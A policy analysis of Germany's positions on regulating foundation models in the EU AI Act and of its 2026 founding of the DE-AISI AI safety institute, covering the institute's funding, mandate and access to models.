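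The critics are right about the source of the danger. In the UK government's text of the declaration, the countries agreed that particular safety risks "arise at the 'frontier' of AI", meaning in the most capable models. The non-paper located risk in applications. Germany could reply that misuse, one of the two dangers in the declaration, is a kind of use. But that reply doesn't cover the other danger, a model that acts against human intent. Such a model has the same flaw whether it is used in a hospital, a bank or a research lab, so classifying applications will not identify it.

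Germany's later position is also hard to reconcile with the clause on developers' responsibility. The clause opens with the statement that safety "must be considered across the AI lifecycle", but the non-paper required no safety tests of anyone. Germany had also accepted that developers of unusually powerful systems have more responsibility than others, and then opposed the only proposal under discussion that would have imposed extra obligations on them. The conflict is greater if the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* was right that Germany had asked for mandatory tests at the summit.

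Germany did better on transparency. The non-paper's compulsory model card arguably went further than the declaration, which only encouraged transparency. The countries had also put risk-based policies "to ensure safety" on their agenda. A code without sanctions is a policy in a loose sense, but it would be generous to say that it ensures safety.

The declaration's flexible clauses left Germany free to propose a code of conduct and to oppose tiers. But the clause allowing different national approaches supports Germany's position less than it seems to, because Germany was helping to write a single law for 27 countries, and the EU had also agreed to the declaration. Parliament's plan was as compatible with the text as the non-paper was.

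Habeck and Wissing endorsed, on Germany's behalf, a description of the problem that was inconsistent with their own policy. This had no legal consequences because the declaration is non-binding, and it broke no promise because the declaration did not commit Germany to legislate. Nor did Germany change its mind after the summit, since Habeck had already argued in Rome for regulating applications.

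### What the negotiators agreed in December

The decisive trilogue opened on 6 December and ended late on 8 December with a political agreement. During the talks, Hacker guessed that the part on foundation models followed a Spanish compromise of 28 November. If so, he said, the "fundamental opposition" of Germany, France and Italy had failed.

He was largely right. Under the final Act, the developer of any general-purpose AI model must keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, including by red-teaming. They must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and intrusion.

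The negotiators tied this upper tier to computing power. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 (a one followed by 25 zeros) floating-point operations, or individual calculations. Spain had originally suggested 10^26, ten times higher, which Hacker thought would probably miss GPT-4 and the other leading models of the day. He preferred 10^24. A developer can try to show that its model does not belong in the tier, and the Commission can add a model that falls below the line. This partly meets Bitkom's complaint about size, because computing power alone does not settle whether a model belongs in the tier.

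| | Non-paper, November 2023 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Models | One regime for all foundation models | Duties for all, and more for models with systemic risk |
| Documentation | A model card for each model | Technical documentation, with an exemption for many open-source models |
| Safety testing | An example of good practice | Mandatory for models with systemic risk |
| Codes | The main instrument | A way to show compliance with the law |
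| Supervision | A body that could check the cards | An AI Office that can demand documents and test models |
| Fines | None at first, perhaps later | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher |

Germany lost on most of these points, including the principle. The Act classifies applications by their use and models by their capabilities, the double system that opponents of tiers had wanted to avoid. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* examines whether this departs from the risk-based design of the original proposal. It does, but the proposal dates from 2021, before ChatGPT, and a design that cannot accommodate the field's most important product needed changing.

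The critics did not get everything they wanted either. Hacker called the duties for ordinary models "relatively harmless" and wanted these models to face rules on cybersecurity and risk reduction too. Two days after the deal, in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (Hacker, 2023), he congratulated the lawmakers but criticised their treatment of foundation models and open source.

### The missing safety tests under the Act

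The developer in the earlier example released a model with a card that did not mention safety testing. Under the non-paper, it faced at most an embarrassing publication and a long observation period. The consequences under the Act depend on the model.

If the model is in the upper tier, the developer must run the tests and document the results. It is in breach if it skips the tests or leaves the results out of the documentation. A company that builds on the model can complain to the AI Office, and a panel of independent scientists can raise an alert. The AI Office can then ask for the results, and an incomplete or misleading answer is itself punishable. If the documents are not enough to decide the matter, the office can evaluate the model through an interface or from its source code. The Commission can order the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or take it off the market.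 It can also impose a fine, which for a company with ten billion euros in annual turnover can reach 300 million euros.

The rules are less clear for smaller models. The documentation has to cover how the developer tested the model and what it found, so leaving out a bad result is a breach. But a developer that never ran a safety test has a decent defence, because the Act does not expressly require one. If the model is open source, free and below the systemic tier, its developer does not have to produce this documentation at all. The non-paper was stricter on that point, at least in its wording, because it required a model card for every foundation model.

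In either of the first two cases, the company that sells software for screening job applicants gains a legal claim to information about the model's capabilities and limits.

### Germany's approval

The member states still had to approve the deal, and for several weeks Germany would not say how it would vote. In its answer to the AfD on 22 January 2024, the German government said it would examine the deal in detail once it had the written text, and would look especially at whether the rules were friendly to innovation. It also repeated its November argument that regulation should start where risks concretely arise, which the negotiators had decided against six weeks earlier.

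The hesitation mattered because German governments usually abstain when the coalition partners cannot agree, and an abstention has the same effect as a no when the Council votes by qualified majority. At a briefing on 25 January, Hacker still said only that the three countries' opposition had "very probably" failed (Science Media Center Germany, 2024). In an open letter to the government about the Act, associations from the cultural and media industries pointed out that their sector added 106.4 billion euros in value, second only to vehicle construction (Initiative Urheberrecht, *AI Act*, 2024).

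At the end of January the coalition agreed to support the Act. The ambassadors of all 27 member states endorsed the text on 2 February, and the Council formally adopted it on 21 May. Germany voted for binding duties that it had spent the previous autumn trying to prevent. By the time of the vote it had little to gain from holding out, because voting no would have put the whole Act at risk, including the rules on applications that the government had always supported. Christmann had also told the committee in November that companies needed certainty above all.

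### The rules in force, and what Germany has asked for since

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Developers of models on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice with chapters on transparency, copyright and, for models with systemic risk only, safety and security. OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Aleph Alpha signed it, and Meta refused. The code is the closest thing in the final system to what Germany, France and Italy had proposed. Under their non-paper, a company outside the code might have escaped its rules, whereas Meta still has the same legal duties as everyone else and has to find another way to show that it meets them.

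Under the Act, the Commission can enforce these duties, including by fines, from 2 August 2026. National authorities cannot fine a developer for breaching them, so Germany's implementing law mostly covers AI applications.

That law came late. Kroet (2025) reported that Germany had missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for telling the Commission which authorities would supervise companies, and that consumer groups and regulators were urging the government to name one. When Science Media Center Germany convened experts for a press briefing on the bill, the moderator had to begin by explaining that the government had not published it the day before, contrary to expectations.

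The cabinet adopted the bill on 11 February 2026, according to appliedAI Institute for Europe's *AI Act* (2025), a lobby register entry that has since been updated. Two days later the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, published it as Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). The core of the bill is the KI-MIG, a law on market surveillance and the promotion of innovation in AI. The KI-MIG gives the central role to the Bundesnetzagentur, the Federal Network Agency, which would supervise AI applications and run a sandbox of the kind Christmann had wanted.

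Meanwhile Friedrich Merz's government was trying to loosen the Act. MLex's *German digital ministry asks for significant softening, delays of EU AI Act* lists a one-year delay, lighter obligations for small and medium-sized companies, and the removal of the fundamental rights impact assessment. Public bodies and some companies must carry out that assessment when they use high-risk systems, for instance to decide on welfare benefits or credit, so abolishing it would make no difference to the developer of a general-purpose model. The twelve-month delay that Germany and France jointly called for in November 2025 was for the rules on high-risk AI. Lighter duties for small companies could in principle help a small model developer, but would be unlikely to help one with a model in the upper tier.

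The Commission went beyond a one-year delay. In its "digital omnibus" of 19 November 2025, a package of changes to EU digital law, it proposed postponing the high-risk duties until December 2027 at the latest for sensitive uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It left the duties for general-purpose models in place. In the debate that followed, some proposals would have moved high-risk products into Annex I-B of the Act, where the Act's requirements apply only through separate product laws. An *Offener Brief* (2026) of 11 March warned that this would fragment the rules and cost companies more in the long run. That argument, too, concerns machines and devices containing AI and has no bearing on the duties of a company like OpenAI.

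Germany has moved the other way on the models themselves. In June 2026 it decided to set up an AI safety institute, which Pralle, Frei and colleagues describe as part of a shift towards government capacity to understand frontier models. In September it was among the states calling for binding safety tests of the most capable systems.

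## From no AI safety institute to a new one, 2023 to 2026

In November 2023 the German government said it had no plans for an AI safety institute. Barbara Benkstein of the AfD had asked in the digital committee what the government knew about the institutes Britain and the United States had just announced, whether it planned one itself, and which existing German body could do similar work. According to the Bundestag minutes of 15 November, Kluckert replied that the government had no information, "und Derartiges ist auch nicht geplant" (nor did it plan anything of the kind). She did not name an existing body. Thirteen days earlier, Germany had publicly taken notice of the British institute and said it looked forward to exploring cooperation, but it had evidently made little progress by the time Kluckert replied.

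The AfD asked again in writing. In January 2024 the federal government answered that it was keeping general track of the British and American plans and was pursuing its own approach of regulating and supervising AI within the EU through the AI Act. It no longer explicitly ruled out an institute, but it did not announce one either, and it again ignored the question about existing bodies.

In its answer, the government treated an institute and a law as alternatives, which they are not. The British and American institutes were meant to develop standards for testing and evaluating models, and somebody has to know how to test a model whether or not a law requires its developer to test it. The government could have made the better argument that the planned AI Office would be able to evaluate models, and that one European office might do this better than 27 national ones.

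### Who did related work

The BSI, Germany's cybersecurity authority, came closest to being an AI safety institute. It says on its website that many of its teams work on AI, both on particular systems, such as those that recognise traffic signs, and on general methods, such as neural networks. Every year it holds workshops with the association of the TÜV inspection companies and a Fraunhofer research institute on how to audit AI systems where safety matters. This work is useful, but testing whether a car can recognise a stop sign is very different from testing whether a language model can hack into a bank.

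The BSI also assessed how AI affected cyberattacks. In heise online's *BSI*, the agency's president, Claudia Plattner, said it expected no significant breakthroughs in AI, especially large language models, in the near future, a forecast that has not held up.

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) already had an institute with almost the same name as the one the government later founded. DLR's *The Institute for AI Safety and Security* describes the institute's work in Sankt Augustin and Ulm on standards-compliant AI, secure data services and autonomous transport. The government also backed MISSION KI, an initiative that Wissing promoted as minister. According to DFKI, the initiative brought together a consortium to develop quality standards for a voluntary German AI seal. The seal was for marketable applications, which fit the government's preference for regulating the uses of AI rather than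 the models themselves.

*Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) points out that the AI Office's supervision of model developers leaves a gap, because national security remains the responsibility of each member state, while the AI Act defines systemic risk by its effect on the EU market. If a model exposed a weakness found only in German infrastructure, that might not be the AI Office's main concern.

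None of these bodies was responsible for testing frontier models before release and reporting the results to the German government. In June 2026, Bitkom argued in *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* that the government lacked a sufficiently detailed picture of what such models could do. This was a lobbying paper, but the government conceded much of the point that month when it decided to pool its capacities for analysing such models.

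### What Germany undertook in Seoul

In May 2024, six months after Kluckert's answer, Germany endorsed a Statement of Intent at the follow-up summit in Seoul. According to Pralle and colleagues, the signatories committed to support the development of AI safety institutes and foster networks between them. The statement describes the institutes' work as "AI safety research, testing, and/or developing guidance" for commercially and publicly available AI systems.

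Pralle and colleagues present the German institute as the implementation of this commitment, and Bitkom also cited Seoul when it argued for an institute. But the commitment did not require Germany to create one, because a government can support the development of institutes by working with those of other countries or by backing the AI Office. The "and/or" also makes the description broad enough to cover a body that only writes guidance. A statement of intent does not create a legal duty, so Germany broke no obligation by taking more than two years to decide.

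The statement was still more pointed than the Bletchley Declaration, which mentioned only "relevant public sector capability". Germany had no plans for an AI safety institute in November, but by May it was promising to encourage such institutes. Without one of its own, it had no obvious representative to send when institutes met, so the BSI filled in. The BSI attended an international meeting on AI standards in Seoul in December 2025, according to Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet KI-Sicherheitsinstitut* (2026), a dpa report.

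### The case for an institute and the case against

By spring 2025, Kira, a small non-profit centre that works on the risks and effects of AI, was lobbying for a German institute. Kira's *AI Security Institute* (2025), a lobby register entry dated 26 March, calls for an independent scientific institute, modelled on those abroad, to work on AI-enabled threats to national security. Kira stressed that it did not want a regulator. Supporters pointed to Britain, whose institute already had more than a hundred employees and had quickly recruited well-known specialists.

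Seven researchers followed in October 2025 with a detailed concept, *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?*, published by CERTAIN, a research centre for trusted AI. Kristian Kersting, Kevin Baum and Patrick Schramowski work at DFKI, and the other four are at the cybersecurity centre CISPA, the University of Freiburg and the Oxford Internet Institute. They proposed a broader institute than the cybersecurity body that the National Security Council seems to have had in mind in 2026.

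Many of the arguments against an institute came from its supporters. Baum warned that simply building another centre would add to the fragmentation of German research. Bitkom did not want the institute to duplicate the work of the BSI or the Bundesnetzagentur, and industry associations argued that other bodies already dealt competently with labour law, consumer protection, data protection and AI ethics. These are reasons to keep an institute small and its task narrow. They would be reasons not to have one only if an existing body were already testing frontier models for the government.

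The European objection is more serious. A developer usually offers the same model throughout the EU, so 27 national laboratories would repeat much of each other's work and compete for the same few experts. The AI Office also has legal powers that a purely scientific institute lacks. But a government may not want to discuss the weak points of its own power grid or intelligence services with an EU regulator, and it has to decide for itself how to protect them. Germany therefore has reason to maintain some expertise of its own, but not to duplicate everything the AI Office does.

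### Mythos and the decision of 8 June 2026

In 2026 Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic with unusual abilities in cybersecurity, became a concrete example for the argument. A model that is good at finding software flaws helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) describes the German debate over whether attackers could use Mythos against the country's financial system.

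Britain was in a better position to judge the model. CERTAIN reports that Britain's AI Security Institute was the only government body outside the United States involved in the release. According to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute*, the institute's extensive testing before release drew international attention. Britain had no comprehensive AI law like the EU's, but it had staff to whom a developer was willing to give access. Germany had to ask others what the model could do, even though it had helped write the EU law.

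On 8 June 2026 the National Security Council decided to set up the DE-AISI. Merz's government had created the council the year before, and the chancellor chairs it. At the same meeting the council discussed the Middle East and ordered a review of the laws on supplying the population and the armed forces in a crisis. The digital and economy ministries had treated the question of an institute as a minor point of AI policy in 2023, but by 2026 the government was treating it as a matter of national security.

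Die Zeit reports that the institute is to pool the state's capacity to analyse advanced models and their risks, deepen exchanges with similar institutes abroad, and work with international partners towards common standards. Karsten Wildberger, the digital minister, said the next day that Britain's institute was the model for Germany's, according to DPA's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* (2026).

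Mythos probably explains the timing of the decision better than the decision itself. The Seoul commitment was two years old by then, and the government already had a finished concept from German researchers. Without an alarming model, though, it might not have acted on either for some time.

A week later Germany's dependence became even clearer. Journalists asked the interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, about the US government's decision to block access to Anthropic models that were good at finding software vulnerabilities. In DPA's *Minister* (2026), he describes a worldwide race in which countries that do not help shape the technology could soon be "among the victims". An institute can tell the government what a model can do if it has access to the model, but it cannot force the US government or an American company to provide that access.

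### A virtual institute

The DE-AISI began work in Berlin on 31 August 2026. Rhein-Zeitung's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026) reported the launch, but a spokesperson for Wildberger's ministry had reportedly confirmed in early August that the institute's core was already operating. Officials call this core "virtual". The institute has no settled legal form of its own, and in its first phase it uses staff and expertise from two existing agencies, which answer to the digital and interior ministries.

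*Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (why.berlin, 2026) describes how the agencies divide the work. The BSI handles security, which mainly concerns what attackers could do with a model or to it. The Bundesnetzagentur handles safety more broadly, including harm that a model causes without any attacker. The BSI has worked on security for years, but dangerous behaviour by frontier models is newer to the Bundesnetzagentur, which is best known for regulating electricity, telephone and postal networks.

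Together, the two halves cover the declaration's two main dangers, misuse and loss of control. Fame Systems' *Germany Launches AI Safety Institute AISI to Assess AI Risks* (2026) reports that the digital ministry, in announcing the launch, cited recent safety incidents and increasingly concrete risks from loss of control. At Bletchley Park, the ministry's predecessor had put more emphasis on opportunities, which the new institute is also to assess.

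The DE-AISI has no regulatory powers. In the earlier example of a developer whose model card said nothing about safety testing, the institute could test the released model much as any customer could and report its findings to the government. It could not demand the developer's own test results, fine the company or take the model off the market. If the model were unreleased, the institute would need the developer's consent to access it.

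That makes trust important, but the Bundesnetzagentur also enforces the AI Act in Germany, which complicates that trust. It coordinates the authorities involved and supervises products in sectors that had no such supervision before, while bodies such as the financial regulator BaFin continue to supervise their own fields (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026).

An American developer might lend the institute an unreleased model, and the testers might find a dangerous ability that the company has not documented. Under the AI Act, the Bundesnetzagentur can ask the European Commission to use its powers over the developer where this is necessary and proportionate for the agency's own supervision. Pralle and colleagues think developers may foresee this and withhold their models. They suggest that the institute share only general findings with the two agencies and nothing confidential about a particular company.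 The BSI has said that the institute will not carry out market surveillance.

A barrier of this kind is hard to build while the two agencies make up the institute, because it would have to separate colleagues. It might also keep information about a dangerous flaw from the authority best placed to start proceedings over it. Wählisch counts what happens when the researchers discover a serious risk among the most consequential questions the government has yet to settle. The government could set a threshold above which the institute must pass on what it knows, and tell developers in advance where that threshold lies, though some would still refuse to cooperate.

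### What the government has not decided

The government has published no long-term plan for the institute. In July 2026 it told parliament that it could not yet give details of the legal structure. After the launch, the two ministries did not answer a press inquiry about staff posts and funding, according to Fame Systems. On 27 October, the Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026) summarised a further government answer (Drucksache 21/8727), which describes a step-by-step build-up but gives no concrete plans for long-term organisation, staff or funding. The government does not appear to have settled these questions in November or early December.

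The German government wants to match the model of Britain's institute, which receives £66 million a year and priority access to computing power. It has not named a sum, so there is no way yet to tell how serious it is. Bitkom asked for at least 100 million euros for the first two years and at least 75 million a year afterwards, and another proposal put the annual budget at 60 million.

Pay may be as difficult as the budget. Wildberger wants to hire world-class experts, but AI companies want them too. Pralle and colleagues cite an industry report by the payroll company Rise, according to which pay for AI safety specialists has increased 45 percent since 2023. Britain lets its institute pay more than the rest of the civil service. German law generally bars bodies that depend on federal funding from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees, a rule known as the *Besserstellungsverbot*.

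Pralle and colleagues therefore favour a limited company (GmbH) wholly owned by the state, modelled on SPRIND, the federal agency for disruptive innovation. A 2023 law lets SPRIND decide for itself to pay above the usual scale when it has compelling reasons. It also lets SPRIND carry 30 percent of its annual federal allocation over into later years, which is useful in a field where priorities can shift within weeks. As Pralle and colleagues acknowledge, these advantages come from SPRIND's special law and not from the company form, so a GmbH without such a law would gain much less. A state-owned GmbH would also lack the kind of independence Kira wanted, because the government, as sole owner, would appoint the director and could issue instructions.

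The institute's mandate is also unsettled. The council's decision seems to concern mainly cybersecurity. Thomas Jarzombek, now a parliamentary state secretary and in 2023 a member of the committee that Kluckert answered, has spoken of a broader institution. The digital ministry has announced a second phase with more subjects and capacity. In the policy proposals, the broader remit includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, as well as loss of control. The institute is also to share security-relevant findings with companies and civil society.

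Pralle and colleagues would have the institute examine specialised models, such as genome models that could help someone design a pathogen, as well as the general-purpose models with systemic risk that the AI Act covers. The declaration's definition of frontier AI already allowed for dangerous narrow systems, so Germany has in a sense accepted the principle. But an institute that starts with borrowed capacity could easily take on too much, so it would do better to test a few models thoroughly, starting with their cyber abilities, than to cover many areas.

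Politicians have argued most visibly about where to put the institute. Saarland campaigned formally for Saarbrücken and Bavaria for Munich, while members of the Bundestag proposed Dresden and Darmstadt. Anke Rehlinger, Saarland's premier, offered to pay the rent for a time. Saarbrücken has a good claim on research grounds because it has DFKI, CISPA and two Max Planck institutes, and several researchers at DFKI and CISPA helped write the 2025 concept. The government chose Berlin for the first phase, reportedly to keep the institute close to the ministries it advises, and seems to have left the location of the second phase open. Saarland's economy minister said he would have preferred a single decision for the whole institute and that the state would try again. Moving or splitting a young institute for regional policy reasons would probably drive away staff it had struggled to hire.

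The DE-AISI's access to models will matter more than its location. Even the British institute, which has a head start of nearly three years, has had difficulty obtaining models before release, according to reporting that Pralle and colleagues cite. Until the DE-AISI can do its own testing, Germany will depend heavily on what partner institutes choose to share.

The DE-AISI does not yet appear to belong to the international network of AI safety institutes. Joint statements with Britain and France indicate that Germany intends it to join, and the institute's staff are already in contact with their counterparts in both countries and with the EU's AI Office.
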